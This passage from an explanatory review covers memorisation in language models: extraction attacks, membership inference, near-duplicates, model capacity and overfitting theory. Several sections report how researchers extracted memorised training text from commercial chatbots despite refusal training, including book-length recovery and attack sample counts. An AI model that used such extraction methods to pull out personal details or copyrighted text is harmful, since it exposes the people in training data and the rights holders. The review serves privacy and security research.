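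The thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. By this standard, the model had memorised more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and nearly a third of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). In the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, only one window passed. Each threshold is the maximum from a single comparison book, so it doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate. But the results don't depend on borderline passages. Raising the thresholds 100,000-fold reduced the three shares only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

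A probability of $10^{-27}$ for a 50-token suffix can still reflect some knowledge of the text, because it is the product of 50 token probabilities whose geometric mean is about 0.29. If the model gave the tokens of an unfamiliar passage a geometric mean probability of 0.1, the whole suffix would have a probability of $10^{-50}$. The next table lists the per-token average for each threshold and the number of samples an attacker would need for a 95% chance of seeing the suffix at least once.

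| Probability of a 50-token suffix | Average per token | Samples needed | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.87 | 3,000 | Threshold in the study of 200 books |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.81 | 100,000 | Limit of a realistic attack, as Cooper and colleagues set it |
| $10^{-21}$ | 0.38 | $3 \times 10^{21}$ | Highest threshold from the paired books |
| $10^{-27}$ | 0.29 | $3 \times 10^{27}$ | Lowest threshold from the paired books |

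No realistic amount of sampling would produce the passages in the last two rows, although the model holds clear traces of them. An attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% counting near matches, although the model had memorised 68.5%.

Which memorised text can be extracted depends on the attacker, though. Beam search can often produce a near copy of a passage in one run when sampling would need a thousand attempts. A longer prefix can also raise a passage's probability enormously, as it did for *Beloved*. An attacker who has the model's parameters can use both methods, but a chatbot customer may be unable to use either.

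The attacker also has to recognise the right answer among the samples. Al Sahili and colleagues tested this on 1,000 training passages from a benchmark for extraction attacks. They used a GPT-Neo model to generate 20 candidate suffixes for each passage, then ranked the candidates with a range of membership inference scores. Choosing the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability produced the exact suffix for up to 50.7% of the passages, and the specialised scores improved on this only slightly, if at all. The benchmark isn't a random sample of training text, so the 50.7% doesn't measure how much models memorise in general. The result suggests that an attacker who can see the model's probabilities needs little extra skill to pick out the right suffix.

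The gap between memorised and extractable text may also matter in court. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes a recent German ruling that ChatGPT contained a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, and a recent English ruling that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of its training images. Lemley and Cooper expect US law to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward, in which case the 12.3% would matter more than the 68.5%.

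### Deployed chatbots

Most of these measurements use base models, which only continue a text. Developers train chatbots further to answer questions and often to refuse requests for copyrighted text, so the split-passage test works poorly on them. When Nasr and colleagues tested the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, it seemed 50 times more private than any earlier model. They then found an attack that made it produce training text 150 times more often than in normal use and three times as often as the base model. The extra training had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it.

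In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They supplied a sentence or two from the start of a book and measured how much of the rest they could recover, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, neither of which refused the request. Across all four systems, the share ranged from 4.0% to 95.8%. Most attempts on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

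These figures come from the best single run on each system, and the settings differed between systems, so they don't rank the four. Newer models have since replaced these systems, and the figures may not hold for today's chatbots. They do show that commercial products could still output text memorised in training in 2025, in some cases at book length.

Memorisation of books is easy to measure because researchers can check a model's output against the published text, but leaks of personal details by chatbots matter more for privacy. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* reports that diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right, leaked substantially less memorised personal information than conventional models when both received the same prefixes.

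*Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* (2025) found that models with better verbatim memorisation of their training text did not necessarily leak more personal details in conversation. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies containing such details, trained them to chat, and then tried to extract the details in different ways. Details were easier to extract from models that were better at processing what they had learned, even when those models were smaller, and some kinds of detail were easier to extract than others.

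A model only has to continue a familiar string of words to recite a biography, but to answer "Where does this person live?" it has to connect the question with a fact that was worded differently in its training text. Since models often learn facts from documents they can't recite, an auditor who tested a chatbot only for recitation could pass one that readily gives out people's addresses. The auditor could also fail a chatbot that had memorised a page of contact details word for word but couldn't answer any questions about them.

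## Do rare texts leak more than repeated ones?

Language models reproduce repeated texts far more readily than texts that appear once in their training data. Most extraction studies have varied only the number of copies, but a text can also be rare because it is the only training example from its subpopulation. Feldman's theory says that accurate models memorise these examples, called singletons, so its conflict with the extraction results may be only apparent.

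A text can be rare because it occurs few times in the training set, or because little else in the training set resembles it. A financial website may publish the same article every day with a different company name and different prices, so each version occurs once but has thousands of others like it. A press release in a language with few web pages may be unlike almost everything else in the training set, even if two hundred sites copied it. Feldman's theory is about the second kind of rarity. Its singletons are rare in both senses, but a study that only counts copies groups them with the financial articles, most of whose text a model could predict from the other versions.

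### The number of copies

Many of the most repeated texts in ordinary web data are licences or simple patterns, which a model may learn easily from only a few copies, so the effect of repetition is hard to isolate. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in Hubble, a set of paired models trained with and without inserted text, by choosing at random how often each text would appear. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. The researchers inserted book and Wikipedia passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions with answers, usually 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times each. They first deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with these texts, to keep the counts accurate.

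The table shows how well an attacker who sees only the model's loss could tell the inserted texts from similar held-back texts. AUC is the probability that the attack rates a random inserted text as more likely to have been in the training data than a random held-back text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. All figures are for models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 8B model | Test questions, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model |
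|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy is barely detectable, and part of the small excess over 0.5 is chance, because the same attack scored 0.52 on the book passages inserted once when run against the twin model, which had never seen them. The best of the four attacks that Wei and colleagues tried reached 0.58 for texts inserted once.

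Exact reproduction of a passage takes more copies in the training data than a detectable change in loss does. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage clearly affected the loss, but it took 16 to affect whether the model reproduced the next 100 tokens exactly after a 50-token prompt. With 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who knew most of it could infer the missing detail almost every time, but one who knew only the person's name did much worse. Short answers took less repetition. For models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the test sets.

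Studies disagree about how memorisation grows with the number of copies. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probability of memorising a sequence rises with the logarithm of the number of repeats, so the first few copies matter most. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) reports that, in models that also learn to fill gaps in the middle of a text, verbatim extraction grows roughly in proportion to the number of repeats. Hubble's membership figures fit neither pattern well, since they hardly change at first and then rise steeply between 4 and 64 copies. The studies measure memorisation differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

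*Position* (2025), which argues that privacy research focuses too much on verbatim recall, claims that text seen fewer than four times in training poses no significant risk. Hubble supports this claim for exact reproduction of the average text but does not rule out exceptions. Carlini and colleagues had already extracted text from GPT-2 that occurred in only one training document.

### Corpus size and timing

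The same number of copies has less effect in a larger training set. On nearly every test, Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the inserted texts less than models trained on 100 billion. Sixteen copies amount to one per 6 billion tokens in the smaller set and one per 31 billion in the larger. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set, and recommend diluting sensitive data by training on more text.

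The longer run also puts more unrelated text between copies, so some of this effect may be forgetting. The 8-billion-parameter models memorised text from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones did, so a developer who enlarges the model along with the training set may lose some of the benefit of the larger set. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times Hubble's larger set, and the experiment doesn't show how the two effects balance at that scale.

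To study forgetting, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models with all the insertions confined to one part of training. The finished model had not memorised the insertions when they came only in the first quarter, but when they came only in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model that saw the same insertions spread over the whole run. In intermediate versions, memorisation of passages inserted 256 times rose while copies were still being inserted, peaked after the last one and then declined.

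One other result seems to conflict with Hubble's. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes a similar test with book passages inserted up to 128 times. Passages introduced in the first 9 trillion tokens seemed to be more strongly memorised than those introduced between 9 and 12 trillion. However, the developers trained the models with a method that limits memorisation, and the models recalled the inserted passages no better than passages they had never seen. With recall this low, any difference is weak evidence against Hubble's result.

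### Near-copies

Many texts that occur only once have near-copies, and a model can learn nearly as much from these as from exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) generated 100 improbable passages of 100 tokens each and inserted each into a different public-domain book. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books for one pass and tested whether an attacker could tell the inserted passages from similar ones the model had not seen.

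| What each book contained | AUC |
|---|---|
| The passage once | 0.59 |
| The passage ten times | 0.90 |
| The passage once and nine versions with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| The passage once and nine versions with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |

Versions with four changes had about 90% of the effect of exact copies (0.28 of the 0.31 gain in AUC), and versions with a third of their tokens changed still had nearly 30%. A later version of the research, in *Nature Communications* (January 2026), uses another measure. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), copies with 10% of the text changed keep 60% to 80% of the effect on memorisation.

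Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the sequences with exact duplicates in the Pile also had at least one near-copy with four or fewer changes, and 10% had as many near-copies as exact copies. This may explain why Carlini and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the training data did not reduce memorisation of sequences that had originally occurred more than about 100 times.

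*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested whether a model can still complete a text when its training data contains no exact copy. The researchers found 1,000 sequences that an early version of OLMo 2 1B could complete word for word, deleted every exact occurrence from the training data and trained the model again. The retrained model still completed a significant share of them. Many of the sequences that such models complete are licences and other boilerplate, so near-copies probably supplied the wording. An exact-copy count of one, or even zero, therefore doesn't show how much material a model had to learn the text from.

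### Texts seen only once

The same uncertainty affects most reports of text memorised from a single exposure. Al Sahili and colleagues recovered about half the suffixes in a benchmark of 100-token passages that each occur exactly once in the Pile. But many of those passages may have near-copies, so the result can't be taken as the extraction rate for text seen only once.

Duan and colleagues searched more carefully for single exposures. They excluded any sequence that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with another training text, and kept only complex sequences, which a standard compression program could shrink by no more than a fifth. They gave 32 tokens of each sequence to successive versions of two models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, and counted the edits needed to turn the 64 tokens each model generated next into the original text.

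The models had not memorised the vast majority of these sequences. But they could still recall a few word for word, or nearly so, over long stretches of training without seeing them again. Some of these seemed forgotten in one version of the model and returned in a later one. Adding small random changes to the parameters also brought some back. Testing only the finished model may therefore miss text that a little more training would bring back.

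This is compatible with the forgetting in Hubble, which describes the average text, but it may not come from a single exposure alone. Duan and colleagues' printed examples include an automated message from a chat channel for Ubuntu users and a website's liability disclaimer. Both look like boilerplate, so the training data could contain many similar texts that share fewer than 30 consecutive tokens with them.

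### Texts unlike the rest

To measure the other kind of rarity, researchers need to know what a model would have predicted if it had not trained on the text. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) adapted Feldman's memorisation score, which checks a single label. They measured the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the true preceding text, and compared models that had trained on the document with models that had not.

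To estimate counterfactual memorisation, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, with 112 million parameters each, on random quarters of 2.1 million news articles. They did the same for general web pages and for Wikipedia. The news models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in training text and 31.1% in new text. As with Feldman's score, the average memorisation score across articles should be close to this gap, about 0.165. Throughout training, 85% of the articles scored 0.2 or less.

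Unconventional texts scored highest. An old press release printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65 and a recipe 0.58. Reports of particular events often scored fairly high. Two articles about share options, which differed mainly in the company and the prices, scored about 0.036 each. A model that had never seen one of these articles could predict it from the others almost as well as a model that had seen it.

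Repetition lowers this score, although it makes extraction easier. Suppose a document has ten identical copies, and each of many models trains on a random quarter of the data. About 92% of the models that miss one particular copy will still see at least one of the other nine ($1 - 0.75^9$), so leaving that copy out changes little. Among the 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39.

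Memorisation scores peaked for documents of intermediate difficulty. The hardest documents, such as badly formatted or foreign-language pages, often scored low because even the models trained on them failed to learn them.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether memorised documents help a model predict new ones, as Feldman's theory predicts. They sometimes did, but the largest effects were between near-copies. One training article raised accuracy on a validation article by 38 percentage points because the two were the same page, collected from both its HTTPS and HTTP addresses. The gain was 12 points for two almost identical reports about a book by Pope Benedict XVI, and smaller for pages that only covered the same event.

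These models made 60 passes through their training data, far more than is usual for large models. A high score also doesn't mean that anyone can extract the document, since the models got more than half the tokens wrong even on their training text.

Evidence from other models on this kind of rarity is thinner and mixed. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and little-read books equally often, expecting models to memorise the popular ones better because other web pages discuss them. The 1-billion-parameter models showed no noticeable difference, and the 8-billion-parameter ones reproduced the popular books only slightly more often. This suggests that a book's fame alone adds little to memorisation once the number of copies is fixed, though download counts are a rough guide to how unusual a passage is. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* cites a study closer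 to Feldman's prediction, in which, among similar languages, models memorised more from those with less training data.

*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that a sequence's overlap with the model's pretraining data affects how the model learns it during fine-tuning. Two sequences that occur equally often in the fine-tuning data may therefore not be equally rare for the model.

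### Random strings

Hubble's invented biographies contain predictable details and random ones, and the random ones are the counterpart of label noise. Even the twin models, which were not trained on the biographies, could sometimes guess a person's nationality from the name, but the email address and the long identification code could not be inferred from it.

With enough copies, the models memorised the random details well, so unpredictability evidently doesn't protect a detail that appeared many times in training. In heavily repeated biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the right email address from 15 similar candidates 86% of the time, when guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. Models could also write out the identification code if the attacker supplied the whole biography up to that point, but given only the name, they produced a generic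 sentence. In one test, occupations were harder to infer than most other details, even though they are ordinary words.

A text that appears once in training leaves only a faint trace in a language model. A minimum-norm interpolator returns a random label in full even if the example appeared once, but the attack on Hubble's biographies reached only 0.54 at one copy. The improbable passages in the fine-tuning experiment reached only 0.59, although each was one copy among 8.7 million tokens rather than Hubble's 500 billion. Frequency relative to the training set therefore can't be the only influence on memorisation. Shilov and colleagues note that memorisation in their setup depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

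### A stronger membership attack

The attacks on Hubble used little compute, so they may have missed signs of membership in the training data that a better attack would detect. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks at a much larger scale than before. The attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of texts, so about half the models have trained on any given text. The losses of those models on the text form one distribution, and the losses of the remaining models form another. The attacker then checks which distribution better fits the target model's loss on the text.

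The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using over 20 billion tokens of web text, and ran each attack with 128 reference models. The figures below are for models that went through their data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard way to use computing power efficiently.

| Parameters (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
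| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

Even this compute-intensive attack stayed below 0.7, and larger models did not consistently leak more. They did leak more when every model trained on the same 8.3 million documents, so the larger training sets in the table probably offset some of the effect of model size.

Repetition raised the AUC here as well. A 44-million-parameter model trained on all its data once had an AUC of 0.620, while one trained on half the data twice had 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, ten passes through the data raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

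Texts that came later in training were more vulnerable, which agrees with Hubble. Longer texts and those with unusual words were also more vulnerable, which is some evidence that rarity in the second sense, having few similar texts, increases exposure. But results for individual texts were unstable: for many training texts, the chance of a correct guess was close to 50%, and shuffling the training data differently could reverse the guess.

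Vulnerability to this attack was weak evidence of vulnerability to extraction, because a model can assign a text a detectably lower loss than it otherwise would and still be very unlikely to generate it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently labelled as members of the 140-million-parameter model's training set. Of these, 713 were members, compared with about 500 in a random thousand. They calculated the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens of each text with the correct next 50. For the most extractable member, this was about 1 in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of generating it at least once.

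### What a low average can hide

Some training texts can be fully exposed even when the AUC is close to 0.5. If an attacker could identify 1% of members with certainty and only guess about the rest, the AUC would be 0.505. The 0.54 for biographies inserted once could mean that 8% of them are fully exposed, or that all of them are very slightly exposed. Al Sahili and colleagues cite research that found a significant number of outliers that were easy to tell apart from other texts, even where membership attacks performed poorly on average.

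In the model that Hayes and colleagues examined, more than a quarter of the attack's most confident guesses were wrong, so it had not found a large group of outliers whose membership in the training data was obvious. The model was small and had seen its data once, and the result may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

The number of texts that can be extracted depends as much on how many there are as on the extraction rate. Suppose a model can reproduce only 1 in 100,000 of the passages that appear once in its training set. If there are a billion such passages, it can reproduce 10,000 of them, but a random sample of 1,000 passages would probably include none of those.

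The findings only partly fit Feldman's prediction. When small models are trained on the same data many times, they memorise unusual documents much more than ordinary ones, roughly as predicted. Large models trained on a text only once usually don't memorise it well enough to reproduce it. This doesn't contradict Feldman's theorem, which describes how much accuracy a model loses by not fitting singletons. The theorem doesn't show that training will fit them, so it gives no reason to expect that text seen once can be extracted.

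A person's details can be both unusual and repeated. If fifty online directories have copied someone's private phone number, the number is still unpredictable, but the model has had fifty chances to learn it. In Hubble, texts went from partly to almost perfectly detectable in the larger model as repetitions increased from 16 to 64, so that number is at greater risk of extraction than one that appeared on a single page.

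## Which assumptions fail for models trained on web text?

Almost every assumption behind the benign overfitting theorem fails for a language model trained on web text. Bartlett and colleagues assume a linear model with squared loss and one numerical output. They also assume that the examples are independent, that no training input is a linear combination of the others, and that the data vary in more directions than there are examples. Finally, they assume that training ends at the shortest parameter vector that fits every label. The table shows what happens instead during pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training.

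| Assumption | In pretraining on web text | Effect on leaks |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits every label exactly | It fits a small part of its text exactly | Less likely for the average passage |
| More parameters than the data demand | Many more tokens than parameters | Less likely for the average passage |
| Squared loss | Log loss | More likely, if training continues long enough |
| One numerical output | A score for every token in the vocabulary | More likely |
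| Fixed features with known variances | Features that change during training | Probably more likely |
| Independent examples without duplicates | Copies, near-copies and overlapping contexts | More likely for repeated text |
| Training ends at the minimum-norm interpolator | Training stops long before any exact fit | Less likely, especially for reconstruction |

Exact fitting can return when developers train repeatedly on a small dataset, as they often do in fine-tuning.

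### How much a model can store

To fit a text exactly, a model has to store whatever its general knowledge of language can't predict. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can store by training small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and learning one sequence doesn't help to predict another. A compression program that uses the model's probabilities needs about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits to encode a sequence $x$. If that is less than 704, the model must have stored the difference.

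The total number of stored bits rose with the size of the training set and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

As an illustration, take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the amount that Morris and colleagues give for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Its capacity per training token is

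$$\frac{3.6 \times 70 \times 10^9}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.017 \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose a good model needs an average of 2 bits to encode a token of new text. To fit the whole corpus exactly, the model would have to store about 30 trillion bits, but it has room for 0.25 trillion. Even if it used all its capacity for this, it could fit less than 1% of the corpus. An exact fit would take about 8 trillion parameters.

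No training method could make this model fit the corpus. A better method might store more than the 3.6 bits per parameter that ordinary training achieved, but 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each contain only 1.12 trillion bits, or 0.075 per training token.

Other estimates of capacity are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found about 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers. These models predicted one label for each four-token input, while those of Morris and colleagues predicted every token of a sequence. The figures may therefore not be directly comparable. At 0.785 bits per parameter, the model in the illustration would have a capacity of only 0.004 bits per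 training token.

### Separating memorisation from generalisation

With real text, a model can save bits without having memorised anything. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that works out $2^{100}$ because it has learned arithmetic. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. If the trained model gives a passage probability $p(x)$ and the reference gives it $q(x)$, then

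$$\text{unintended memorisation} = \max\left\{0,\ \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right\}.$$

The rest of what the model has learned about the passage counts as generalisation. In the earlier example of Dana's phone number, a model that had not memorised the number gave the ten digits a probability of about $10^{-10}$, and a model that had memorised them gave 0.35, so the unintended memorisation is about 32 bits.

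The researchers then trained models on web text with all duplicates removed. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew past the models' capacity, they stored less about each passage and relied more on general patterns. The extraction rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for passages the models had never seen, so with enough data, the predictability of the text explained all the successful extractions.

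Membership inference also became harder. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a ninefold increase in training data reduced the attack's score from 96% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Morris and colleagues predict that this simple attack, which uses only the loss, will do no better than guessing on an average passage once there are 100 or more training tokens per parameter, and the model in the illustration has more than 200.

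### Fitting a few sequences exactly

A capacity of 0.017 bits per token is an average, and a model can use far more on some sequences than on others. Dana's ten digits need about 33 bits, the capacity of nine parameters. At 2 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens needs about 200,000 bits, less than a millionth of what the 70-billion-parameter model can store. So Llama 3.1 70B could memorise nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book but only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Much smaller models also fit some sequences exactly, such as the licences that OLMo 2 1B could complete in *Train Once, Answer All*.

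The benign overfitting theorems don't apply to these sequences. They assume a model that fits every training label, and they bound its average error on new inputs. If a model fits only 1% of its text, the theorems can't show whether memorising that part harms its other predictions, or whether an attacker can extract it. An attacker may still be able to extract a memorised phone number even if the model can't fit the whole corpus.

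The parameters that fit the memorised sequences also have to predict the rest of the corpus. If we treated those sequences as a separate, small interpolation problem, the shortest parameter vector that fits them would therefore not describe the model.

### Log loss and many outputs

Under squared loss, an example stops affecting training once the model's output equals its label. Language models instead minimise log loss, which keeps falling as the probability of the correct token approaches 1. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of this on a linear model with noisy yes-or-no labels and at least as many directions as examples. The parameter vector settles into the maximum-margin direction, but its length grows without limit, so the model becomes increasingly confident.

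Suppose a hospital's program has learned the right rule, and new diagnoses depart from the rule at random 5% of the time. The program should give the rule's answer a probability of 0.95, for an average loss of 0.20. If it gives 0.99999, it is still right 95% of the time, but its average loss is 0.58 because each miss has a loss of 11.5. Doubling all of its parameters would raise the average loss to 1.15 without changing any yes-or-no answer.

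Wu and colleagues prove that the excess log loss grows without limit if training never stops. If training stops at the right time, the excess log loss tends to zero as the number of examples grows, for every problem in their setting. When only the yes-or-no answers count, an interpolator still needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best possible error rate on a broad class of these problems, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. The right stopping time depends on the true parameters, so a developer would have to estimate it from held-out data.

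Log loss can either reduce or increase leaks. Developers who watch the loss on held-out text have a reason to stop training before the model fits the noise. If they continue, training pushes the probability of each training token towards 1, which makes verbatim extraction possible.

Leaks are more likely when a model outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary instead of a single number. As with the linear models that had one label per example, more outputs give an attacker more equations, at least if the service reveals its probabilities. Each label is also part of the next input, so an attacker who recovers the labels recovers the text.

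### Features that change during training

The linear theorem assumes that the features of each input are fixed. The variances of these features determine the effective ranks, which determine whether overfitting is benign. A neural network's features change during training, so there is no fixed list of variances from which to calculate the ranks.

Learned features can also contain pieces of the training data. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small image network whose inputs have two patches, a signal that determines the label and random noise. The training method adds further random noise to protect privacy. During training, each filter becomes a sum of its starting value, a multiple of the signal and multiples of the training examples' own noise patches. The network learns the signal if it is strong enough. If the signal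 is too weak, the network memorises examples. It fits the training set through their noise patches, so its parameters hold irrelevant details of individual examples and it predicts new cases badly.

In Feldman and Zhang's experiment on small photographs, the network memorised far fewer labels when only its last layer was retrained, on fixed features, than when the whole network was. This also suggests that learning the features makes leaks more likely, although neither result is about text.

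Recent theorems cover transformers that learn their features under log loss, but only very simple ones. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer transformer trained on data with some labels flipped. Each input has two tokens, one carrying a signal and the other random noise. The result depends on $N \cdot \text{SNR}^2$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and SNR is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise. When this quantity is above a certain constant, overfitting is benign: the model can fit its training data almost perfectly while its error rate on new data approaches the share of flipped labels. When it is below another constant, the model learns the noise and the loss on new data stays high.

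The theorem requires inputs of very high dimension. With 100 examples, signal and noise vectors of equal norm, and a target training loss of 0.1, each token vector would need at least $100^4 / 0.1^4 = 10^{12}$ dimensions, ignoring constants. Token vectors in real models typically have hundreds or thousands.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove a related result for image transformers trained on images that an adversary has altered. When the alterations are small, the model learns much as it would from clean images. When they are moderate, its attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each part of the input gets, barely learns, and the model behaves like a linear one. In both cases, the model can fit the training data nearly perfectly and still have low error on new images. But the training labels contain no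 noise, so the result doesn't show that the model can fit wrong labels harmlessly.

Both theorems apply to models that give each whole input a yes-or-no label. A theorem about language models would have to account for thousands of possible next tokens, overlapping contexts, and a model too small to fit all of its data.

### Dependent and duplicated examples

Consecutive tokens in a document have almost the same context, so a language model's training examples are not independent even if no document repeats. Many documents do repeat, which makes them more useful to memorise. Suppose a passage takes 100 bits of capacity to store. Storing it lowers the total training loss by 100 bits if it occurs once, and by 100,000 bits if it occurs 1,000 times. A model with limited capacity can therefore reduce its loss most by storing repeated text, which fits Hubble's finding that memorisation rises steeply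 with the number of copies.

For the same reason, the reassuring extraction results of Morris and colleagues may not hold for ordinary web text. The web dataset they started with was already deduplicated, but 1% to 2% of its sequences became duplicates when cut to 64 tokens. They removed these too, and stress that careful deduplication is extremely important for measuring extraction rates.

### Where training stops

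Pretraining usually ends while the model could still fit its training text much better. *Position* notes that developers typically make very few passes over large, varied datasets. The final parameters depend on the data order, the step size and when training stopped, so they are not the minimum-norm solution of any fitting problem.

Developers use weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step and so favours solutions with a smaller norm, much like a ridge penalty. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that when data are plentiful and each example is used once, stronger weight decay gives a worse loss at every compute budget.

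Stopping training early makes it less likely that training data can be reconstructed from the parameters, because the attack of Haim and colleagues relies on an equation that holds only near the end point of very long training. A language model also has far fewer parameters than its corpus has tokens, and reconstructing a whole training set seems to require far more parameters than that. Verbatim extraction does not require very long training or that many parameters, because the attacker works from the model's predictions.

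### Repeated passes over scarce text

Computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, which gives developers more reason to reuse text in training. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on the same 75 million tokens 100 times. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 540 million bits. At its best, it needed about 5.8 bits to encode each token of new text, or 434 million bits for 75 million tokens. By this rough estimate, it could have memorised its whole training set.

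The overfitting was harmful. The loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes and then rose for the rest of the run, ending well above its level after a single pass. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones delayed the lowest loss to pass 28 and reduced it from 4.015 to 3.841. Combining milder replacement with other changes, such as predicting some text backwards, reduced it to 3.805.

The most accurate models trained on scarce text are therefore ones that developers kept from fitting it exactly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that the best weight decay for repeated data was 30 times the usual value. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that randomly masking some of the input helps further when combined with strong weight decay.

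A model with enough capacity to memorise a dataset may not do so. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where a model can either memorise the answers or learn the rule. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers but learned the rule without memorising first, because they could learn it faster. In a separate test with random labels, which have no rule, the number of passes needed to memorise a dataset rose with the share of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill, so a larger model needs fewer passes to memorise the same data. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes for a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 for one that fills half.

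### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are often tiny compared with the model, so exact fitting is much easier. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions of up to 10,000 tokens each. The runs compared below all had 51,200 training steps but split them differently between new and repeated examples. A set of 400 solutions contains at most 4 million tokens. At 2 bits per token, a 7-billion-parameter model would have room for about 3,000 such sets.

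The table shows the share of training tokens that the model ranked first, and its average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science.

| Passes × examples | Olmo3-7B, training tokens | Olmo3-7B, tests | Qwen3-4B, training tokens | Qwen3-4B, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% | 100.0% | 22.9% |
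| 128 × 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% | 100.0% | 12.4% |

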